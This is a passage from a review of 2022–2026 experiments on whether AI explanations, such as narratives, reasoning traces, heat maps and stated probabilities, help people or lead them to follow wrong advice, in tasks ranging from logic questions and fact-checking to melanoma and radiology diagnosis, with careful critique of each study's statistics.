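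Accuracy did not differ detectably between the four groups (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often with the neutral narrative than with the prediction alone, and probably also with the persuasive narrative. The extremely persuasive narrative had a smaller effect, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. In an exploratory breakdown, much of the extra following came in cases where the AI was wrong.

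This null result doesn't rule out a small effect on accuracy. If the AI is right 70% of the time and a narrative makes people follow both right and wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often, accuracy rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. An experiment with 80 people per group answering 20 questions each could easily miss a gain or loss of that size. The result does count against Marusich and colleagues' prediction, made before they collected the data, that accuracy would fall as the explanations became more persuasive.

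In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) looked at trust and at who feels responsible to explain why giving people reasons might lead them to follow wrong advice. In their online experiment, 200 people classified prices with an AI's help, and some of them also saw feature attributions. The researchers counted how often participants switched from a correct first answer to the AI's wrong one, and how often they switched from a wrong first answer to the AI's correct one.

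The explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Participants who found the AI more transparent gave up correct answers for wrong advice less often, other things being equal. But they also thought the AI was more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with giving up correct answers more often. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects on the acceptance of correct advice.

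That would explain why experiments often find no overall effect on accuracy, since two effects can cancel out. However, the evidence for the separate paths is weaker than evidence from a randomized comparison, because the experimenters controlled who saw the attributions but not who trusted the AI or felt less responsible. A person inclined to defer to machines might report both more trust and less responsibility, and would accept more wrong advice with or without an explanation.

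People may also respond to the presence of an explanation while paying little attention to its content. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with forecasts of a household's electricity use, but all 2,730 judgements came from language models standing in for human readers. The models rated their confidence at 3.81 out of 5 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with one written for a different week. Their accuracy stayed between 45% and 48%. In another test, where the data behind the forecasts was corrupted, the models flagged 30% of the bad forecasts without a narrative and only 15% with one, because the narratives described the corrupted data as though it made sense. It is unknown whether people would be misled in the same way. The closest human evidence is the earlier hotel-review experiment, in which randomly placed highlights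 raised accuracy nearly as much as real ones.

### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace gives the reader more information than a polished paragraph, since it may include expressions of doubt or changes of approach. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, tested whether seeing the trace helps people solve LSAT-style problems. The 559 participants, all in the United States, answered ten questions using a chat assistant. One group received only the assistant's answers. A second received each answer with a short summary of the reasoning. A third saw the full trace, and then had to press a button to see the answer. The researchers chose questions on which the assistant was right exactly half the time.

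People who saw only answers got 6.18 questions right on average, and people who saw summaries got 6.11. A 95% confidence interval for the effect of the summaries runs from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 2, so a large benefit is unlikely, at least for problems like these. Yet participants who saw summaries trusted the assistant more (3.83 against 3.61 on a five-point scale) and found it more interesting to use.

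The full-trace group did worse, with 5.46 correct answers on average. The difference is statistically significant, but its cause is uncertain because GPT-5's full traces are not available, so Fernandes and colleagues gave this group a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b. The two models were equally accurate on the ten questions, but participants could also ask follow-up questions, and the smaller model may have answered those less well.

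The full-trace group also had a button, which was meant to make people settle on a tentative answer before they saw the model's, much like the thinking-first designs in the meal experiment. In their written comments, only 21% of this group described working out an answer and then comparing it with the model's, while 35% said they mainly took the answer from the model. In the summary group, which had no button, these shares were 29% and 27.5%. Evidently, people do not necessarily use a delay to think, particularly when they have a long text to read in the meantime. One participant complained that the responses were "so incredibly long", and others asked the assistant to shorten them.

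All three groups overestimated their performance, guessing that they had answered about eight questions correctly. The full-trace group overestimated its score the most, by 2.44 questions compared with 1.74 for the answer-only group, because its members made similar guesses but scored lower.

Unlike the participants in that experiment, those in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) mostly could not work through the problems themselves. They were high-school graduates, and the problems were mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The 125 participants, in five groups of 25, each saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. They earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

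| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the full trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4, which is also a gain when half the answers are right. The researchers conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but the table doesn't support this for traces.

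"False trust", the measure that gives the paper its title, raises the same objection. It is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and it was highest among people who saw no explanation (47.3%) and lowest among those who saw arguments on both sides (40.9%). Palod and colleagues acknowledge the 47.3% figure in a footnote and attribute it to people having nothing else to rely on.

The arguments for and against still look promising because they were the only form that both raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by more than a few points. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a drop of 7 points. A larger experiment would have to confirm the drop.

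Participants' opinions of an explanation were a poor guide to how useful it was. They found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding the AI in 83% of cases, but the full trace in only 56.5%. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found a trace unhelpful, they accepted only 36% and judged 67% correctly. Most answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a muddled trace served as a warning. A summary or an argument written afterwards may remove that warning.

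Traces helped here but, if anything, hurt in the LSAT experiment. One difference between the experiments is how much people could do unaided. Among participants who said they could not solve a problem, 59% of judgements were right with the trace and 47% with the answer alone. Among those who said they already knew the answer, 64% were right with the trace and 80% with the answer alone. These subgroups are small, but the direction of the differences fits Guo, Ustun and Hullman's argument that such explanations help people who cannot extract all the information from a case themselves.

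### Recovering from the AI's errors

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) made the same kind of comparison on two very different tasks. The first used picture puzzles from the RAVEN set, in which the solver picks one of eight options to fill a gap in a three-by-three grid of shapes. The second used LSAT logic questions. The participants were university students in science and engineering, who earned 10 shekels for each right answer.

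In a preliminary experiment, 27 students answered each picture puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of that answer, which was either a narrative or a heat map. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after students saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Confidence was about the same before and after the AI's answer, and rose only with the explanation. On puzzles where the AI was wrong, students were right 34% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation.

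For the main comparisons, Cohen and colleagues put 20 students in each group and chose ten questions, six of which the AI answered correctly. Some groups saw a narrative explanation, while others saw the probability the model gave to each option. They counted a recovery when the AI was wrong but the student chose the right answer. This is harder than rejecting bad advice, because the student must also pick the right answer from several other options.

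| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Followed the AI when right | Recovered when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture puzzles | Narrative explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Picture puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions | Narrative explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions | Explanation by LSAT experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
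| Logic questions | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The narrative gave the lowest recovery rate in the picture puzzles and the highest in the logic questions. In an earlier version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues concluded from the picture puzzles that explanations substantially suppressed people's ability to recover from the AI's errors, and that showing probabilities led to significantly higher accuracy and recovery. They withdrew this conclusion in the latest version, where the revised test of the recovery difference gives p = .055, just short of the usual threshold for significance. They now describe the probabilities as only "descriptively" strongest in that task and conclude that no single form of support was consistently best.

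The change is sensible because the comparison rests on so little data. Twenty students who each faced four AI errors had 80 chances to recover. The narrative group recovered 13 times and the probability group 30 times. This large gap may well be real, but a few unusually stubborn or trusting students could account for a good part of it.

Even if the gap is real, probabilities may not be the better design for picture puzzles. The students who saw narratives also followed the AI's right answers more often, by 8.4 percentage points. They did worse overall because the researchers had made the AI wrong in four cases out of ten. If both groups had behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, they would have scored the same at an AI accuracy of about 72%. The specialised puzzle-solving model from the preliminary experiment scores 87.9% on the standard test set. With an AI that accurate, the narrative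 group would have scored about 76% and the probability group about 71%, both well below the AI on its own. But people might become more trusting, or less careful, with an AI that seldom fails.

On the logic questions, the narrative raised accuracy by 24 points compared with the AI's answer alone. Of those points, 16 came from students following correct answers more often and 8 from better recovery. The difference in accuracy among the four groups is highly significant. The result for recovery is less certain because the paper gives the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, which may be a copying error.

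Several things could explain why narratives worked so much better on logic questions than on picture puzzles. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a reader can match a verbal argument directly to a verbal question, but has to translate it into shapes to use it on a picture. The probabilities were also more informative in the picture puzzles, where the model spread them over several options when it was uncertain, so students could see that it might be wrong. In the logic questions, the language model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so students had little indication of its errors. The model and the quality of its explanations changed along with the task, so the experiments can't separate these causes.

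The logic result contrasts with that of the much larger LSAT experiment, in which a summary of the reasoning added nothing. Different starting points may explain part of the difference. Cohen's students scored 48.5% with the AI's answer alone, below the 60% they would have scored by copying it every time, so an explanation could have helped them a lot just by persuading them to follow it. Participants in the larger experiment already scored 62% with an assistant that was right only half the time, so they had less to gain from following it more. Cohen's students also read an explanation written for the answer, while participants in the larger experiment read a summary of how the model had reached it. Cohen's experiment had only about 20 people in each group, compared with nearly 190 in the larger one, so the 24-point gain needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

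A machine can also use the probabilities without showing them to anyone. For the picture puzzles, Cohen and colleagues considered a rule that uses the AI's answer when its top two probabilities are far apart and the student's answer otherwise. This rule would have been right 69.5% of the time, more often than the AI alone or any group of students. The researchers applied it to answers they had already collected, and treat it as a benchmark, not a tested system.

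### Evidence that people can inspect

If explanations are useful because they make AI advice easy to check, it may be better to show people the evidence than to describe it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this in fact-checking. Its 208 online participants saw eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI gave a verdict of true or false and stated its certainty as a percentage, and participants could click to open two documents. One group saw nothing more. A second group also read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

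| Shown with the verdict, certainty and documents | Used the AI's verdict when it was right | Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between groups are small enough that they could be due to chance. In every group, participants used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones. They told right from wrong far better than participants in the exam-problem experiment, where people given no explanation accepted 60% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but fact-checkers can check the AI's reading against the documents in front of them, while a school-leaver has no way to check its answer to an advanced physics problem.

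The explanations made people less likely to open all the documents. In the group without explanations, 83% opened them all, compared with 55–57% in the two groups with explanations. People seem to have partly used the explanations as a substitute for reading the evidence, although Warren and colleagues found no reliable increase in overreliance as a result. Participants who trusted the AI more also tended to use its explanations more and the documents less. If the explanations had been less accurate about the documents, this habit might have harmed their decisions more.

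Easy access made people more likely to consult the documents. In earlier experiments with links to outside sources, people followed them only 10–28% of the time. Here the documents opened on the same screen, and only three of the 208 participants never looked at one. However, the experiment can't show how much the documents improved decisions, because no group judged the claims without documents.

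In an early trial of the task, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true and set no time limit. People read the documents, decided for themselves and often ignored the AI. To give them a reason to look at the AI's verdict, the researchers changed the question to whether to use it and allowed five minutes per claim. Outside a laboratory, a person with good evidence and enough time may have little use for an AI's recommendation, and even less for an explanation of it.

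### Pooled results

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of many experiments and found that people given an AI's recommendation and an explanation did better than people who worked alone, but no better than people given only the recommendation. Most of the explanations were attributions, rules or similar cases, because the analysis came before language models made narrative explanations common.

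*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses 106 experiments to compare people working with AI to either working alone. It reports differences in standard deviations, which makes different tasks comparable. People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to this shortfall. Because these figures estimate the overall effect of combining people and AI, measuring the effect of an explanation itself requires experiments that compare explained with unexplained recommendations.

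The 2026 experiments give a sense of how widely that effect varies. The comparisons below are between people who saw only the AI's answer and people who also saw an explanation.

| Experiment | Explanation | People per group | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, logic questions | Narrative | 20 | +24.0 |
| Cohen and colleagues, picture puzzles | Narrative | 20 | +3.5 |
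| Palod and colleagues, exam problems | Full reasoning trace | 25 | +6.6 |
| Palod and colleagues, exam problems | Arguments for and against | 25 | +6.6 |
| Palod and colleagues, exam problems | Argument for the answer | 25 | +4.5 |
| Fernandes and colleagues, LSAT-style problems | Summary of the trace | 187–189 | −0.7 |
| Fernandes and colleagues, LSAT-style problems | Full reasoning trace | 183–187 | −7.2 |

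All the gains come from groups of 20 or 25 people. Of the two comparisons with more than 180 people per group, one shows no gain and the other a loss. Small experiments produce extreme results more often, in either direction, and striking results are easier to publish, which is a reason to give the larger experiment more weight. But it used only one kind of problem, and the loss in its last row may be due to the change of model. An average of these seven numbers would tell us very little, because people could check the answer in only some of the tasks.

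*Explainable artificial intelligence improves human decision-making* (Leichtmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that explanations also helped visitors in a mushroom-picking experiment at a public art festival, outside the usual online setting. Recognising mushrooms resembles the exam problems in that most people know little about it and have a lot to learn from the screen.

### Short tasks and paid volunteers

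These experiments are good at separating outcomes that people often confuse. They show that an explanation can raise trust without raising accuracy, and that people can follow an AI more often without getting better at judging when to follow it. Because participants are randomly assigned to receive explanations, these effects cannot be due to more careful people choosing to read them. The same findings would be very hard to get from bank or hospital records, because it may take years to find out which recommendations were right.

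Laboratory experiments are a poor guide to how much accuracy a workplace would gain or lose. Researchers often choose difficult questions and make the AI wrong 40% or 50% of the time, because otherwise they would see too few errors to study. As the picture puzzles showed, an explanation that does worse than the alternative under those conditions could do better with a more accurate AI.

Most participants also have little or no private information, so these experiments don't test explanations where they should be most valuable. On the other hand, participants often know very little about the task and can gain from explanations that would tell an expert nothing new. Results from lay participants can therefore understate or overstate how much explanations help professionals, depending on the task.

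Participants' incentives also differ from those of professionals. A participant who accepts a wrong answer loses 25 cents or a few shekels. In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, the advertised bonus depended on guessing one's own score correctly, not on the score itself. The maze experiments showed that higher pay alone can reduce overreliance, so professionals with more at stake may check more carefully. Professionals may also have a reputation to protect. Participants are anonymous and have no supervisor watching them, so these experiments cannot test Li and colleagues' claim that hiding reasons helps people who fear looking incompetent.

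A session usually lasts between twenty minutes and an hour and covers eight to twenty cases. That is long enough to record a first reaction, but too short to show whether people learn from explanations where the AI tends to fail, or stop reading them after a hundred cases. Most of these experiments also didn't tell participants during the task whether they had been right, which makes learning harder. The experimenters showed everyone the explanation, and in one experiment slowed the text down so that people would read it. In practice, a busy decision-maker who has to open the explanation may never see it.

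## Experiments in medical diagnosis

Physicians have the training, and often the private information, that most online volunteers lack. Experiments with physicians have so far produced conflicting results. Primary care physicians diagnosing skin conditions did best with the AI's recommendation alone, while radiologists did best with long step-by-step explanations.

### Heat maps and a biased model

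Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from a flawed model. In the study, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read short accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were causes. In six cases they also saw an AI's predictions, and half of the clinicians were shown a heat map over the X-ray as well. The predictions came from a reasonably accurate model in three of these cases and from a deliberately biased one in the other three.

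One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the model's heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of anything in the lungs. A clinician who understood such a map could have seen that the prediction was worthless.

Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them. The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 lost points, with a 95% confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 to a recovery of 7.2. This interval rules out a full recovery but not a useful partial one. Jabbour argues that the heat maps failed because a clinician has to understand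 both what a heat map is and what the particular one means. For example, colour over the ribs helps only a clinician who infers from it that the model was estimating age.

Explanations have added little to specialists' accuracy in reading medical images. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, then rose to 87.7% with an AI's prediction and to 88.5% when a heat map was added, though the last increase could be due to chance. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), written reasons and highlighted regions raised dermatologists' trust and confidence compared with an ordinary AI. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* (2025) reports that explanations also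 raised accuracy, by 2.8 percentage points over an AI without them.

### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared four ways of presenting an AI's advice about photographs of skin. All participants saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. One group saw only these, while the other three groups each saw one addition, which was a heat map, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a narrative explanation.

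In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training took a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma, then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An image classifier made the AI predictions and was right about ten of the photographs (83.3%). GPT-4V, an early language model that can read images, then wrote a narrative justifying each prediction, including the two wrong ones, so the narratives were not faithful reports of how the classifier worked.

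| Shown to lay people | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a narrative explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The changes are in percentage points from the same people's accuracy without AI, which averaged 69.7%. Every kind of explanation made people follow the AI more, whether the AI was right or wrong, and narratives had the largest effect.

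Compared with the bare prediction, the narrative adds 13.4 − 8.6 = 4.8 points when the AI is right and takes away 21.1 − 14.6 = 6.5 points when the AI is wrong. By the net-gain formula, the narrative is worth adding only if the AI's accuracy is above 6.5 ÷ (4.8 + 6.5), or about 58%. At 83.3% accuracy, it adds 0.833 × 4.8 − 0.167 × 6.5 = 2.9 points, which matches the overall difference in the table.

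The same calculation gives a higher threshold for the prediction alone. Showing it to lay people lowers their accuracy unless the AI is right at least 14.6 ÷ (8.6 + 14.6) = 63% of the time. On these estimates, an AI accurate enough to show to lay people without a narrative is also accurate enough to show with one.

That conclusion is fragile because Xu and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the four formats, so the 2.9 points could be chance. The extra harm from narratives when the AI was wrong was only just significant (p = 0.035). The calculation also assumes that people would respond the same way to a less accurate AI, and that all errors are equally harmful. Someone who dismisses a correct suspicion of melanoma because of the AI may delay treatment for months, while someone who is wrongly alarmed may lose only an afternoon at the clinic. If losing a correct decision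 does more than about 3.7 times as much harm as gaining one does good, the narrative does net harm even when the AI is 83.3% accurate. The AI mostly helped people recognise harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Since half the photographs showed melanomas, accuracy on those can only have risen by about 1 point.

Lay people also found it hard to judge the narratives. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, narratives raised accuracy by about 12 points more than heat maps did. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. This did no harm when the AI was right, but it left them vulnerable to its mistakes.

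The misleading narratives generally described a real but faint or ambiguous feature as a textbook sign of melanoma, such as a difference in shape between the two halves of a mole. A lay reader can see in the photograph that the halves differ a little and feel that the reason is correct, but can't judge whether that much asymmetry matters.

### Physicians and the bare prediction

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, from a set covering 34 conditions, and the AI was correct about 79% of the time. Without help, the physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases. The bare prediction raised their accuracy by 25.8 percentage points and the narrative by 17.7, the smallest gain of the four formats. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed with any format.

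Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise. They argue that a physician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the explanation against it, whereas a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, calls expertise a "firewall".

The data can provide little evidence that physicians were protected from the AI's errors, because they would rarely have been right without the AI. For example, a physician who would have answered "eczema", which is wrong, might instead adopt the AI's suggestion of "ringworm", which is also wrong. This is overreliance, but it doesn't change accuracy. To detect it, the researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

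Their measure of deference has the same weakness. They call people "deferential" if they got some answers right when the AI was right and none when it was wrong. If the AI was wrong on two cases, a physician who ignored it and had an 11.5% chance of getting each case right would miss both 78% of the time. Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students and found that they were more often deferential than physicians. Students may well follow the AI more, but knowing less about skin disease would produce the same result.

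The physicians' larger problem was relying too little on the AI. With its help, their leading diagnosis was right in about a third of cases, but copying the AI would have made it right in nearly four-fifths. Accepting more of the AI's advice would therefore have helped them, and the narrative explanation seems to have been the least effective at getting them to do so. A trained reader can find a reason to dispute in such an explanation and may then reject a correct diagnosis. Li and colleagues' averaging effect would also make physicians defer more when they see only the prediction.

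The 8.1-point gap between the bare prediction and the narrative may also be due to chance. Its confidence interval runs from 20.7 points in favour of the bare prediction to 4.4 in favour of the narrative (p = 0.268). The experiment had fewer than 40 physicians per format, too few to establish which is better for physicians in general.

One advantage of narratives was that physicians who read them were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with narratives, against 0.08 without AI. A physician who recognizes that a diagnosis may be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist, so this could be valuable even if the first diagnosis is no better.

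### Seeing the AI's advice first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. Half of the participants made a diagnosis, saw the advice, and then decided again. The other half saw the advice with the photograph, made a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the advice hidden.

Final accuracy was almost the same either way. The differences, 0.5 points for lay people and 2 points for physicians, could be due to chance. But the share of deferential participants was 8.4 points higher among lay people who saw the AI's diagnosis first. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, in the group with narratives. Xu and colleagues conclude that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

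The evidence for this is weak. The increase among lay people was not significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. The 153 physicians were split among eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so a 19-point rise amounts to three or four people. Deciding first is still an easy precaution, and it reduced overreliance for some people in the earlier experiment on replacing ingredients in meals.

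### Step-by-step explanations in radiology

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result for explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases, giving 2,020 assessments in total. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists answered in free text.

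One group worked without AI. The other three saw advice from GPT-4, which was given a different instruction for each group. The standard instruction was simply to diagnose the patient, the second was to list five possible diagnoses with reasons, and the third was to explain its diagnosis step by step.

| Format of the advice | Average length | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% confidence interval) |
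|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 63 words | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five diagnoses | 209 words | 65% for the top diagnosis | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step explanation | 189 words | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

The 12.2-point gain combines the effects of the AI's advice and its explanation. The 7.2-point difference between the step-by-step and standard groups (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2, P = 0.040) is a closer estimate of the effect of the explanation alone.

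Part of that difference must come from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers as well as its explanations, so it was right in 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. Radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis about 90% of the time when it was right. When it was wrong, they gave it roughly 30% of the time, so at most 70% of their diagnoses in those cases could have been right. Correcting one wrong recommendation would therefore raise accuracy on that case by 20 to 90 points. Averaged over the 20 cases, that accounts for 1 to 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

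Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did better than the standard group (P = 0.016). When they kept only the cases in which the AI was equally right or wrong in all formats, the step-by-step group scored 94.0% and the standard group 89.6%, but the benefit was not significant. They point out that this comparison leaves out cases where the AI's help may have mattered most. It may therefore understate the benefit.

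The standard output also included a short explanation. For a woman with a mass behind one eye and tumours in her liver, it listed the main findings and what they suggested, then gave a diagnosis of cancer that had spread, probably from the eye. The experiment therefore compares a long explanation with a short one, and the difference in effect between a long explanation and none could be larger or smaller.

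The result weakens further with other adjustments. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills, the step-by-step group led the standard group by 7.0 points, which was no longer significant (P = 0.081). They report the same figures for the standard group's lead over the group without AI, so one set may be a copying error. Their other estimates imply a difference of about 8 points. Adjusting for decision time and the length of the advice and answers cut the lead to 2.5 points, but this adjustment is probably too severe because step-by-step explanations are naturally long.

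Spitzer and colleagues think that the step-by-step explanations helped radiologists spot the AI's mistakes, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI 30.4% of the time with step-by-step explanations, 30.6% with the standard output and 80.0% with the list. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation contained errors, the step-by-step group followed the AI more often than the standard group (94.0% versus 81.2%). But the step-by-step group followed right diagnoses slightly less often when the explanation was sound (90.8%). Radiologists who were checking each step should have followed right diagnoses more often when the explanation was sound, although the cases behind these percentages differ.

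The list performed poorly even though it was the longest of the three formats, which counts against the idea that more text is enough. It left radiologists more likely to accept a wrong leading diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete and so discourage people from thinking of a sixth. The radiologists nevertheless found the three formats about equally helpful.

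Spitzer and colleagues cite research that found diagnostic suggestions most useful before physicians had formed a hypothesis. That conflicts with Xu and colleagues' advice to let the clinician decide first. Early suggestions may lead physicians to consider more diagnoses, but may also make a wrong suggestion harder to dismiss.

### Medical students and stated uncertainty

If an explanation makes advice too persuasive, stating how uncertain the AI is might restore some caution. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 257 medical students in Wuhan, China. Each student answered 15 questions about which of five drugs to prescribe, dividing 100 points among the drugs before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. Accuracy was the share of points placed on the right drug. Students earned more for accurate answers, which also increased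 a donation to patients.

The AI was right on 73.4% of the questions in the test bank, while the students averaged 61.7% on a preliminary test. Half of the students saw a single recommended drug, and the others saw the AI's top two drugs with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. Half of each group also read the AI's reasons.

| Advice shown | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
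|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0% | 10.4% |
| One drug, with reasons | 95.6% | 7.3% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% |
| Two drugs with probabilities and reasons | 91.7% | 11.6% |

Averaged over both kinds of advice, reasons added 6.3 points when the AI was right and subtracted 4.9 when it was wrong. Reasons would therefore help overall if the AI were right more than about 44% of the time, and in this experiment they added 3.3 points overall. They also made students more certain of their answers, even when the AI's advice had misled them.

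Khanna and colleagues infer that stated probabilities make explanations more dangerous. When the AI was wrong, reasons lowered students' accuracy by 6.6 percentage points if they saw probabilities but by only 3.1 points if they saw a single drug, and the smaller drop was not statistically significant. But students who saw probabilities were more accurate on the AI's errors both without reasons (18.2% against 10.4%) and with them (11.6% against 7.3%). This suggests a milder reading, that probabilities protected students in both cases and reasons removed some of the protection. Whether reasons weakened the protection is itself uncertain, since the difference between 3.1 and 6.6 points is only about as large as its standard error. However, students who saw probabilities also put less weight on the AI's right answers.

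The effect of reasons depended heavily on the student's initial opinion. Reasons raised final accuracy from 74.6% to 88.4% when the student was wrong at first and the AI was right, but lowered it from 35.7% to 21.3% when the student was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Khanna and colleagues propose showing reasons only to less competent users, which they estimate would raise the overall gain from 3.3 to 4.7 points. The standard errors of those estimates are 1.3 and 2.1 points, so the advantage could easily be due to chance. They value the policy at $2.59 billion a year, assuming 500 million diagnoses and a cost of $11,000 per error. That figure is unreliable, because those assumptions give about $259 billion, a hundred times as much.

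### Expertise, task and AI accuracy

Expertise does not reliably protect people from bad advice. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, hospital clinicians' accuracy fell 11 points when they used a biased model. In Wuhan, the AI's errors reduced accuracy more among the best students than among the weakest. On the cases the AI got wrong, the AI's reasons lowered accuracy from 25.5% to 15.5% among the quarter of students with the most accurate first answers, and from 9.2% to 6.6% among the quarter with the least accurate. Experts know enough to reject bad advice, but they also start with more right answers that it can overturn. A fair comparison would count how often experts and novices adopt the same wrong recommendation on cases that experts usually get right on their own.

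Differences between the tasks may explain more. A trained reader can compare a prescribing explanation with the patient's cholesterol levels and treatment targets, and a radiology explanation with the written history as well as the scan. A narrative about a mole describes shapes and colours that the reader has to interpret, and a reader who agrees with the description may still be unsure of the diagnosis. Similarly, written reasons helped with the logic questions discussed earlier but not with the picture puzzles. But the medical experiments also differ in their participants and models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

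Most of these tasks also left out private information, which in theory gives explanations much of their value. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment saw only a photograph, without the patient's history or an examination. GPT-4 received the same descriptions and images as the radiologists. The clinicians judging respiratory failure did have symptoms and laboratory results in addition to a model's reading of the X-ray, but heat maps helped them only slightly, if at all. Clinicians may find a heat map too hard to combine with evidence such as a blood test.

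AI accuracy has the clearest effect. The table shows the break-even calculation for experiments that report results separately for right and wrong advice, and in which participants got enough answers right on their own for wrong advice to lower their accuracy.

| Participants | Explanation | Extra gain when the AI is right (points) | Extra loss when it is wrong (points) | Break-even AI accuracy | AI accuracy in the experiment |
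|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | Heat map | 0.9 | 0.7 | 44% | 83% |
| Lay people | Similar images | 2.3 | 2.4 | 51% | 83% |
| Lay people | Narrative | 4.8 | 6.5 | 58% | 83% |
| Medical students, one drug shown | Narrative | 6.6 | 3.1 | 32% | 73% |
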